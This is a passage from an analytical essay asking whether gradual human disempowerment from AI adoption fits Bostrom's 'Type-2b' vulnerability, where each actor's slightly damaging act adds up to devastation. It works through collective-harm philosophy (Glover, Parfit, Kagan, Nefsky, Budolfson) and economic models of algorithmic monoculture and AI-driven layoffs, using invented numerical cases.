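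Someone who thinks that a Type-2b act must do more harm than good could also accept case B, because a great many of its handoffs, 667 out of 1,000, meet that test. The beneficial early handoffs were as necessary to the outcome as the harmful later ones, but this view treats them as harmless preliminaries and attributes the loss to the later ones. If the later 667 had been the only handoffs, the firms would have lost about 3 in total instead of 5,000.

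The reason is that nearly all of the damage comes from handoffs in combination. A total of 0.015 times the square of the number of handoffs equals 0.015 for each handoff plus 0.03 for each pair of them. With 1,000 handoffs there are 499,500 pairs, which account for 14,985 of the 15,000. Assigning each pair's damage to the later handoff is a convention, and splitting it equally would make every handoff responsible for 15, as in case A.

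Whether a handoff is damaging can also change over time, because a handoff usually stays in place. When the first firm lets AI do its purchasing, the firms as a group gain 9.985 a year. Once every firm has followed, the first firm could reduce the total yearly cost by 29.985 by going back to human buyers, but it would lose 10 itself, before counting its tiny share of the saving. Its handoff now does net harm, although it did net good at first and the firm has changed nothing since. Greenhouse gases that do their damage decades after they are emitted are similar in this respect, and Bostrom includes those.

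If cases A and B were both scaled up until the loss was devastating, it would be odd to count A as Type-2b but not B. The firms in both cases have almost the same incentives, lose the same amount and need the same kind of help. The cases differ in whether the early acts did more harm than good at the time, and Bostrom gives no reason to think he cared about this.

### Which case is closer to real handoffs?

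Gradual disempowerment probably resembles case B more than case A. A company that automates a tenth of its jobs still needs people for the other nine-tenths, and they can still strike. Once it has automated nine-tenths, a further handoff removes some of the last workers who could strike. Kulveit and colleagues graph a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. In a world like that, early handoffs would benefit workers as well as owners.

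Kulveit and colleagues also describe two ways in which one party's handoff can make things worse for others, and both would tend to grow. If companies expect AI to take over a kind of work, they and their potential employees have less reason to develop human skill at it, which makes the takeover more likely and harder to avoid. And as more conversation, news and entertainment passes through AI systems, a person who prefers not to use them misses more. The first person to rely on an AI adviser does practically no such harm to her neighbours, but once most of them rely on one too, the remaining few may have to follow to take part in ordinary life.

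None of this shows how the damage from handoffs really grows. The square in case B is just a simple way to make the damage rise, and real damage might stay flat for years and then jump. Some handoffs might reduce the total. For example, a trade union that uses AI instead of its own researchers to read an employer's accounts could gain more leverage from a better reading than it loses by needing fewer researchers. Kulveit and colleagues say more research is needed on how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence. Until someone works that out, we can't assume that every handoff adds to the damage.

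### Does the contributory reading let in too much?

One worry about the contributory reading is that nearly everything people do adds to some harmful total. If every small contribution counted as a Type-2b act, the category would seem to include shopping, parking and having lunch. Kahn faces a similar problem when she considers whether people have a duty never to contribute to aggregative harm. So many actions in a modern society make small contributions that a strict ban could be paralysing, and some of the contributions are worth making anyway. People in rich countries may contribute to harm when they buy goods from poorer ones, but the trade also benefits people there. Kahn settles for a duty to take reasonable precautions, which for her herders means trying to set up a collective agreement.

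The definition prevents this by requiring that the acts together amount to civilizational devastation, and most tragedies of the commons fall far short of that. One of Hardin's examples is the American national parks, where growing crowds wear away what visitors come to see. "There is only one Yosemite Valley", he writes, and its ruin would be a loss, but it would leave the world's population and economy more or less as they were.

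Cases A and B fail the same test as they stand. If each of the 1,000 firms started with an income of 1,000, a loss of 5 each would be 0.5 per cent. If each started with an income of 8, the same loss would be more than 60 per cent, which would count as devastation if these firms were the whole world economy and the loss lasted more than a decade. The handoffs and incentives are the same in both versions, so only the size of the loss relative to the firms' income decides whether there is a vulnerability. A reader can therefore interpret "contribution" broadly without making the category more common than devastation.

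The devastation condition, however, applies to the whole set of acts and doesn't determine which acts belong in it. Defining the relevant action as "using AI" would include the trade union along with the companies that automate their workforces. So "slightly damaging" still matters, because each kind of handoff has to pass the contributory test by making the harmful total larger.

For gradual disempowerment, the answer also makes much depend on whether the outcome meets the devastation condition. Fifteen per cent of people dying is easy to recognise as devastation, but in the milder versions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich while they lose their influence. A critic who accepts that handoffs contribute to that outcome can still deny that it is devastation.

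The handoffs that are hard to class as "slightly damaging" are the first 333 in case B, which do net good when somebody makes them, and the official's checked summary, which may harm nobody. The early handoffs in case B still do a small harm that one can measure and trace as it grows. If the summary harms nobody, even its contribution to the total is hard to find.

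## Harm that appears only in the total

The official who saves an hour with a checked summary may appear to harm nobody, even if a great many handoffs like hers reduce people's influence. Each handoff might do a little harm that nobody notices, or handoffs might be harmless individually but disastrous together. Bostrom describes the acts in a Type-2b case as "slightly damaging", which implies that each does some harm. The second possibility would violate this harm-per-act assumption.

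Philosophers have argued about cases like this for half a century. Julia Nefsky calls the difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm". People who look only at the effects of their own act seem to find no reason against it, even if the result is terrible when everyone does it. The debate is mostly about whether these people act wrongly, but much of it depends on whether any single act does harm.

### Beans and buttons

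The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of a 1975 essay, imagines a hundred defenceless villagers eating lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. The bandits plan to return a week later but now have scruples. One of them points out that each plate holds a hundred beans, and that one bean makes no noticeable difference to the pleasure of a meal. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, though no single bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager's meal.

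Glover thinks the bandits have confused two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate with 999 votes loses to a rival with 1,000 just as completely as a candidate with 500 does. A "discrimination threshold" is only a limit on what people can notice, and the harm rises smoothly on both sides of it. Someone who runs a heater during a power shortage might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

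Glover is inclined to make one exception. If a person can be sure that so few others will use their heaters that nobody will notice the combined effect, he would count the harm from that person's heater as zero. The same heater could then be harmless one winter and harmful the next, depending on how many neighbours use theirs. He thinks this is paradoxical only to people who believe that the usefulness of an act never depends on what others do.

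Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave a crueller version of the example. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times, and although the victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, he ends the day in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but none of the "Harmless Torturers", as Parfit calls them, makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

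Two plausible claims together imply, absurdly, that a thousand turns of the switch don't hurt. The first is that pain can't get worse by an amount the sufferer couldn't possibly notice. The second is that if each step in a series leaves the pain no worse than the step before, the last step leaves it no worse than the first. Parfit rejects the first claim because he thinks people can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. On this view, each Harmless Torturer harms a thousand people very slightly, and the sum is as large as the harm he used to do to one. Someone who rejects the second claim instead can say that no torturer harms anyone, though together they harm a thousand people. Parfit argues that the torturers act wrongly either way, so he doesn't need to settle which claim is false. But the harm-per-act assumption is compatible only with rejecting the first claim.

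Unnoticed harms are easier to establish for handoffs than for pain. Pain is the best example for anyone who thinks that unnoticed harms don't exist, because pain is bad mostly for how it feels. But people could lose much of what is at stake in gradual disempowerment without feeling the loss. A union whose members have become slightly easier to replace is in a slightly worse position even if nobody in it has noticed.

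### Kagan's trigger

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that a large harm can never be made up entirely of harmless acts. He is defending consequentialism, the view that an act's results decide whether it is right. Acts that are harmless individually but terrible together would be a problem for that view.

He finds two basic ways such a case could arise, and real cases may combine them. In the first, one act triggers the harm and the others do nothing. In the second, every act makes a change too small to perceive, but the total change is perceptible.

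His main example of a trigger is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms and orders another crate of 25 only when he has sold 25. Each customer has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more bird ordered. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger order is proportionally less likely. More generally, suppose that *n* acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and that nobody knows which act is the trigger. Each act then has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and does good worth *g*/*n*. If the acts together do more harm than good, each act therefore does too, in expectation.

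Kagan then corrects a simplification in this story. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away, not just the 25th. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference, not even the 50th customer, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. Only the final number of customers matters, not their place in the queue. Somebody who has no idea how many others will come should still think there is one chance in 25 that the total will be an exact multiple of 25, so the expected effect remains one bird.

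Kagan illustrates imperceptible changes with an imagined torture machine that has a thousand switches. The victim is asked at each setting whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to keep giving that answer, even with all thousand switches on, when he is in agony. So at least two neighbouring settings must feel different. The difference might be slight: he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten, or detect the change only by comparing each setting with zero. Kagan concludes that these are also trigger cases, with many small triggers, and that the same calculation applies to all cases.

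A shorter argument needs neither chickens nor switches. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes it from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who was writing about people who cheat when gas is short. Write H(*k*) for the harm done when *k* people act. Then:

H(*n*) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(*n*) − H(*n* − 1)]

Each bracket is a marginal harm, meaning the harm one more act adds given how many people have already acted. If the total is large, the brackets can't all be zero, and one or more must be at least as large as the average. This argument requires only that the harm has a definite size at every number of acts. If it does, a series of acts can't end in disaster when every act is harmless given the earlier ones, but it can when nearly every act is.

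### A threshold nobody can see

Case C applies this to handoffs, using the thousand firms from cases A and B. The firm that makes each handoff again gains 10. The loss is again 15,000, spread evenly over all the firms, but it all occurs at once when the number of handoffs reaches a threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Handoffs after the threshold cause no further loss.

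In case C, before anyone acts, each handoff has a one in 1,000 chance of being the trigger, so its expected harm is 15,000 ÷ 1,000, or 15. That equals the actual harm from each handoff in case A, but 999 of the 1,000 handoffs in case C will trigger nothing.

Each handoff without a loss makes the next one riskier. After 500 such handoffs, the threshold must be one of the 500 remaining numbers, so the next handoff is twice as likely to cross it as the first was.

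| Handoffs so far without a loss | Chance that the next is the trigger | Its expected cost | The maker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 900 | 1 in 100 | 150 | 0.15 |
| 998 | 1 in 2 | 7,500 | 7.5 |
| 999 | certain | 15,000 | 15 |

A firm stands to gain 10, so self-interest would stop only the very last one, and only if all the others had been lucky. Managers who looked back on 900 harmless handoffs might well feel reassured, although the next would be ten times as risky as the first. (This assumes that the threshold definitely exists. If there might be none, a long safe run would be some evidence for that.)

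Case C satisfies the harm-per-act assumption in expectation, since each handoff might be the trigger. Expected harm is the sensible measure because Bostrom defines Type-2b by the incentives people have before they act, when nobody can tell which handoff is the trigger. A stricter view would count only harm actually done, so 999 of the handoffs wouldn't be damaging, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has damaged nothing.

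### A lake with no last fish

Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that some harms may have no trigger. One of her examples, quoted in Richard Yetter Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), is a fishing village. If everyone takes one fish too many, the population can no longer replenish itself. Kagan thinks some particular fish must have been the one too many. Nefsky suggests there may be "no sharp boundary" between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't. If so, there is no fatal fish for anyone to have even a small chance of catching, and Kagan's calculation doesn't apply. One could say the same of gradual disempowerment, since nobody will ever be able to identify the handoff at which people lost their influence.

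*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* offers what I think is the natural reply, that such cases may simply involve harm that comes in degrees.

Each missing fish might make the population's recovery slightly slower or less likely. Although "able to replenish itself" is a vague description, the number of fish in the lake next spring is definite. "Having influence" is also vague, but the number of officials who could refuse an order is definite, and so, more or less, is the chance that a strike will succeed. Handoffs can lower both without crossing a sharp boundary.

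Mattias Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is false. One weakness is that Kagan treats the torture victim's answers as a reliable guide to his pain, but a hesitant man might answer differently on two occasions while feeling exactly the same. This matters much less for wages, staffing or votes, which don't depend on anyone's report of how they feel.

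In another objection, Nefsky accepts Kagan's triggers. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), also by Chappell, quotes her version of the Harmless Torturers, which has only one victim. Each torturer's expected harm is a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain, which a clear benefit to the torturer could outweigh. But a thousand torturers would together do harm equal to 200 barely perceptible differences and receive a thousand clear benefits. If each benefit outweighs each harm, the total benefit also outweighs the total harm, so the result isn't a disaster on balance, however unfair it is to the victim. A fifth of a barely perceptible pain is also still a slight harm, which is enough to count as "slightly damaging".

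Nefsky's later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), argues that an act can make progress towards an outcome without determining whether it happens. If this is right, a handoff could help to bring about disempowerment even if people would have lost just as much without it. The contributory reading of Type-2b would then remain tenable where the harm-per-act assumption fails.

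### Buffers

Budolfson accepts for the sake of argument that triggers exist, but disputes the odds of hitting one. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. The 18,001st sale is therefore a trigger, and Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each purchase causes about one extra shirt on average. But anyone who knows the sales record knows that Richard will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is practically zero.

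Budolfson argues that a person's chance of being the trigger depends far more on how far the expected total is from the tipping point than on how many people are involved, so it can't be assumed to be 1/*n* merely because there are *n* of them. People often know something about that distance. Meat goes out of date at every stage between the farm and the shop, and this waste can absorb a single customer's decision. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the US government tend to keep as many cattle as their permits allow, whatever one shopper does. Even small buffers like these can absorb one person's decision if they are reliable.

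Alastair Norcross, whose version of the argument Budolfson also criticises, replies that complicated supply chains don't undermine the calculations, and that even significantly different calculations could still justify giving up meat. A more direct answer for handoffs is that they usually stay in place, so each one leaves less room for the next. Richard's buffer, by contrast, refills each month when his count restarts at zero, so a shirt bought in March doesn't bring April's sales any closer to 18,001.

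The T-shirt buyers also never reach the tipping point, so they don't cause a disaster together. In a Type-2b case people do reach it, so if a buffer held permanently, there would be no vulnerability.

### Using up the margin

Budolfson's point still changes case C. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold lies between 900 and 1,000, with each of the 101 numbers equally likely. None of the first 899 handoffs can trigger the loss. After those handoffs, the firms are 8,990 better off in total and nobody has lost anything. The 900th handoff then has one chance in 101 of costing 15,000, an expected cost of about 149.

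Each of the first 899 handoffs is harmless in the sense that it leaves nobody worse off, given what others have done so far. But each uses up some of the margin that would have kept later handoffs safe. Whether that is a harm depends on what happens next. Kagan's correction about the 67 chickens gives a way to calculate any harm, though he doesn't discuss this kind of case.

Only the final number of handoffs matters, so the first firm's handoff can make the difference just as the last one's can. A firm's handoff makes the difference if the threshold is exactly one more than the number of other firms that hand off. That can't happen with fewer than 899 others. With 899 to 999 others, the chance is one in 101, whether the firm moved first or last.

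| What the other 999 firms do | Expected cost of the first firm's handoff to the group |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 899 hand off, by choice | 0 |
| A cap stops all handoffs at 899 | 10, which another firm would have gained |
| All of them hand off | about 149 |

If there is no cap and the first firm isn't sure what the others will do, it should multiply 149 by the chance that at least 899 of them will follow. The expected loss exceeds the gain of 10 once that chance is above about 7 per cent. In a Type-2b situation the chance would be much higher than that, since nearly everyone has a reason to act. So in this version of case C, the harm-per-act assumption holds only in the sense that each early handoff uses up some of the margin. The early handoffs do no harm at the time, but they are dangerous because the incentives will lead others to hand off tasks too.

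The calculation assumes that one firm's handoff doesn't affect anyone else's decision. Glover describes "spirals" in which one person's action leads others to do the same. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell, and nobody can predict where the spiral will begin or how quickly it will accelerate. If an early handoff pushes rivals into copying it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, it uses up more than one handoff's share of the margin.

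### The railway to Ithaca

In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how people can lose something they all value in this way. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in weather that stopped cars and planes. Many travellers drove or flew on fine days and counted on the train for the bad ones. Fares no longer covered the cost of the service, so the railway withdrew it.

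To test whether the travellers wanted this, Kahn proposed that each ask how much he would have pledged every year to keep the trains available. If that was more than he spent on tickets, as Kahn thought it was in his own case, the market had undervalued the service. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his general point that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and this leads to a large market decision *X*, they would not necessarily have voted for *X*.

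Invented figures show where the harm comes in. Suppose a line costs $21,000 a year to run. A thousand residents each buy two $12 tickets, one for a fine day and one for a snowstorm, so the line takes in $24,000. Each would pledge $30 a year to keep the line. Then residents start driving on the fine day. Once 250 have switched, the line only breaks even, and the next to switch puts it into loss. If all of them drive, revenue falls to $12,000 and the line closes, although the residents would have pledged $30,000 to save it. The first 250 drivers did no harm that anyone could have found in the accounts, but they used up the $3,000 surplus that kept the line out of loss.

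Human skill can be a fallback of the same kind. A clothing company that has replaced its fabric buyers with AI can hire new ones if the system fails, as long as other companies still employ buyers and somebody still trains them. Each company that stops hiring removes some of the demand that keeps the trade alive. If they all stop, a software failure could leave every one of them with no buyers to hire, including those that would have paid to preserve the trade. This could happen if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, companies have less reason to develop human skills.

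A trade would probably decline more gradually than a railway, because buyers retire one at a time and the remaining ones become harder to find. Some of the harm would come before the trade disappeared, as hiring slowed and staff became less experienced. That makes the harm-per-act assumption easier to defend for skills than for railways.

### One actor, a thousand steps

In both examples, the people who lose the fallback are largely those whose choices removed it, but each still depends on what the others do. Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case involving only one person. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from zero, which is off, to a thousand. Each week he can stay where he is or receive $10,000 to go up by one, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings,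 so going up always seems worthwhile. Eventually he is in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero.

Parfit's old-fashioned torturer also produced severe pain through a thousand unnoticeable steps, but Quinn's man inflicts the pain on himself and has a good reason for every step. Quinn concludes that he should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he reaches it.

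Gibbard's sum implies that if the pain at each setting had a definite cost in dollars, the steps couldn't all be worthwhile. A thousand steps earn the man $10 million, and he would give up more than that to undo them, so at least one must cost him over $10,000. Quinn rejects this approach. He thinks the man can reasonably prefer each setting to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. Kagan remarks that a victim may need to compare each setting with zero, so another possible explanation is that the man keeps making the wrong comparison.

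A government could do something similar without any rival pressing it. A ministry might hand AI one function a year, starting with filing, then forecasting, drafting and eventually decisions about benefits. Each year the ministry works a little better, and ministers notice no change in their own control. After twenty years, nobody there understands the system well enough to overrule it, and the ministers would give up all the savings to regain that power. Since competition didn't cause the problem, an agreement with other ministries wouldn't have helped, but it might have helped to compare their control with what they had twenty years earlier.

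One such ministry isn't a Type-2b case, because that type requires a great many actors. Thousands of institutions doing the same thing at once could be one. Each handoff would then benefit the institution compared with the previous year but not compared with the start, and the institution would bear some of the harm itself.

### Handoffs that change nothing

The assumption that each act does some of the harm fails outright when there are more acts than the total effect requires. Parfit imagines a thousand altruists who each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. The cart holds exactly a thousand pints. If you add another, one pint overflows, and any one of the altruists could have left out his pint without making a difference, even though together they help the men.

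Harm can have the same structure. Keep the threshold between 900 and 1,000, but suppose there are 2,000 firms, all certain to hand off. No single refusal could prevent the loss, so given what the others do, no firm's handoff adds any expected harm. One of the handoffs between the 900th and the 1,000th still triggers the loss, as Gibbard's sum requires, but the loss would have happened without that firm too. Stronger incentives make the total more likely to overshoot the threshold, which is a problem for anyone who holds that every act in a Type-2b case makes things worse.

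Bostrom doesn't seem to want that, given his remark that one actor's caution "would do basically nothing". One emitter's caution still reduces warming slightly, because each extra tonne of greenhouse gas adds some. But if the harm begins at a single threshold and the final total is far above it, one actor's caution can have no effect at all. It would be strange to exclude such a case from the category only because the incentives were so strong that the disaster no longer depended on any one actor.

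Substitution can also reduce the harm of a handoff, but it removes the harm only in extreme cases. Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it otherwise. Similarly, if a clothing company keeps its human buyers and loses its customers to an automated rival, software ends up choosing the fabric anyway. The company's own handoff would then make no lasting difference to the number of human buyers. Glover answers that the side effects often matter, since a scientist who refuses on principle may influence colleagues. A company that holds out for two years also keeps six people in the trade for that time.

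Some uses of AI don't add to the total harm. If the official with the checked summary spends the hour she saved on other work, and the ministry still needs as many people, her handoff doesn't reduce anyone's influence. But suppose the ministry leaves one post unfilled for every 1,600 hours a year that software saves, which is roughly one person's working year. Her summary then contributes 1/1,600 of a lost post by Glover's principle of divisibility, or has a one in 1,600 chance of causing the loss of a whole post by Kagan's calculation. The expected loss is the same either way, and whether there is any loss depends on what the ministry does with the saved time.

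## Models and studies of AI use that helps each user and costs the group

The thousand firms in cases A, B and C lose as a group because of the invented figures. Real handoffs follow the same pattern only if whoever hands a task to AI ends up better off and many such choices together leave the group worse off. Economists have derived both results from assumptions about how firms hire and sell and how people learn. Other researchers have looked for the pattern in scientific papers, hospital records and conversations with a chatbot.

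### When everyone follows the same advice

A more accurate tool can make a whole group's decisions worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

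Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each do better by hiring with the same algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people in total if both kept their own evaluators. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but firms that share its ranking overlook the same people, while separate evaluators make different mistakes, so one may spot an excellent candidate the other missed. The theorem assumes that a firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and that it does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Under those conditions, such an algorithm exists however good the evaluators are. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

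An invented example with just three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them, produces the effect. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, so an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person one firm hires.

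| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 62.07 | 61.44 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.83 | 61.79 |

The firm does better with the algorithm in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each gets 61.79, slightly less than the 62.07 they would get if both kept their evaluators. Whichever firm hires first gets 73.6 on average with the shared algorithm, up from 71.4 with two evaluators, while the firm that hires second gets 50.0, down from 52.7. The chance that nobody hires the best candidate rises from 11.6 to 12.7 per cent.

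When one firm switches to the algorithm, it gains 1.76 and its rival loses 0.63, because the adopter is now more likely to take the best candidate before the rival can. When the rival follows, it gains 0.35 and the first adopter loses 2.04. Both adoptions harm the other firm, but only the second does more harm than good. Case B showed the same pattern with a thousand firms, and here it comes from a mechanism proposed for other reasons.

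The loss in this example is about half a per cent. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators, and in another case the total is about 4 per cent lower with the algorithm. Under a different standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much a hiring market of a related kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture, meaning reliance on the same algorithm, does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

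These totals measure only the quality of the people hired. An applicant rejected by one firm can currently try another, but if every firm uses the same algorithm, she may have nowhere else to go. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat this as a separate concern. This loss of options is closer to disempowerment than a half-per-cent fall in the quality of new staff, because workers' leverage depends partly on being able to go elsewhere.

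Scientists may be converging in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural-science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who do not, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who use it take an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who do not.

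To measure the range of topics the papers cover, Hao and colleagues placed them in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured the width of the region that a batch of papers spans. This width was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. They also found 22 per cent less engagement among scientists in AI research. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* uses the phrase "lonely crowds" to describe this pattern, in which many papers cluster around a popular topic but with less interaction among them.

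The benefit to individual scientists looks large, but AI may not have caused all of it, because ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to use AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces such differences but cannot remove them all. Most of their data cover older kinds of machine learning, and they describe their analysis of recent generative AI as preliminary.

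The evidence of a cost to science as a whole is weaker. The 4.63 per cent is the difference between AI papers and other papers. Because AI papers are less than 1 per cent of the total, they can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Whether they narrow it at all depends on whether they replace work on neglected topics or are written in addition to it.

A biologist who uses AI on a popular problem with plenty of data probably harms nobody. If she would otherwise have studied a neglected problem, that problem loses one researcher, and a thousand similar choices could leave it with none. On the contributory reading, this is enough for her choice to count as damaging, though her paper would be hard to call damaging in any ordinary sense.

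Hao and colleagues also find that teams using AI have fewer junior scientists, which bears more directly on whether people are still needed. These teams have 1.99 junior scientists on average, 31 per cent fewer than the 2.89 in other teams. The difference in established scientists is much smaller, with 3.58 in teams that use AI and 4.01 in others. Junior scientists who work with AI have a better chance of leading projects later. But if AI causes part of the difference in junior scientists, team leaders gain by needing fewer beginners, while people who might have joined lose a way into science. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, adds a theoretical reason to worry about convergence. In its model, replacing specialised sources of AI knowledge with a single global one makes people learn less well about at least one subject.

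### When firms lay off one another's customers

When a company replaces its workers with AI, they have less to spend, and much of that lost spending would have gone to other companies. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite this case in *The AI Layoff Trap* and ask why firms would keep replacing workers when they can all foresee the loss of demand.

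Their answer follows from a short calculation. Take the values from one of their graphs, with seven identical firms in an industry, and suppose that each firm has 100 tasks and pays a wage of 1 for each. AI does a task for 0.3, so a firm that automates one saves 0.7. The other effects are these:

1. The worker who did the task recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage from another job or from benefits, so her income falls by 0.7.
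2. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so its sales fall by 0.35.
3. The seven firms share the sales equally, so each of them loses 0.05.
4. Tasks get steadily harder to automate. Fitting AI into a firm's 10th task costs about 0.10, into its 35th about 0.35 and into its 65th about 0.65.

A firm compares the saving of 0.7 with its own lost sales of 0.05 and the cost of fitting the AI in, so it stops after 65 tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 of lost sales and each stop after 35. In general, there are *N* firms, and each automated task saves *s* and reduces sales across all firms by *ℓ*. A constant *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, while the share that would maximize their joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. These formulas apply when both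 shares are between zero and one. The gap between the shares widens as *N* rises, because each firm bears less of the loss it causes.

| Tasks each firm automates | Saving on labour | Cost of fitting AI in | Lost sales | Change in profit | Income of the firm's original workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 | +1.6 | 54.5 |

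Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasize that this excess automation harms both workers and owners. In this example, both are worse off at 65 tasks than at 35. Compared with no automation, however, the owners are still slightly better off, while the workers lose almost half their income. Any firm that went back to 35 tasks while the others stayed at 65 would lose 4.5, and each of its six rivals would gain 1.5.

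Owners can also end up worse off than if nobody had automated. Suppose every task is equally easy to automate, workers spend 90 per cent of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose work recover none of their wages. Each automated task then saves a firm 0.7 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.9, but the firm's own sales fall by only about 0.13. So all seven firms automate every task, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. They face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two clothing companies, except that lost wages cause the damage. Hardly anyone spends 90 per cent of their income in one industry, so the example makes more sense as a rough picture of a whole economy.

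In this model, even the first automated task does harm, because a worker loses income and every rival loses a little revenue. The lost sales per task stay constant, as the cost did in case A, so the assumption that each act does harm holds without relying on thresholds or probabilities.

But the model leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. It assumes that the firms produce as much as before and that prices fall when people spend less. Anyone whose income has not changed can then buy more for the same money, so part of the firms' lost revenue is a gain to their remaining customers. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to AI that raises output, they similarly acknowledge that their measure understates what people gain from lower prices.

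The result also depends on what happens to the workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, total spending would rise and firms would automate too little, because each would receive only a seventh of the extra sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because workers displaced in the past have had large, lasting earnings losses. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale and speed at which falling profits would reveal the problem. They describe it as a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis.

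The last column of the table matters more for gradual disempowerment than the lost sales do, because people whose income has nearly halved have less influence over what firms produce. Lost sales are not in themselves a loss of human control. A transfer from the state could restore people's spending, but it would not restore their leverage over firms.

### When people stop learning

A good decision usually takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that people who work out their own cases also produce a little general knowledge for everyone else. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug in her own system may post an explanation online. AI that gives good advice about particular cases gives people less reason to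 make this effort. They then make better decisions today but add less to the general knowledge people will need for later decisions.

The model keeps account of general knowledge with a single equation. Write *X* for the current stock, *E* for what people's effort adds to it and *D* for the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. The stock in the next period is then given by:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*

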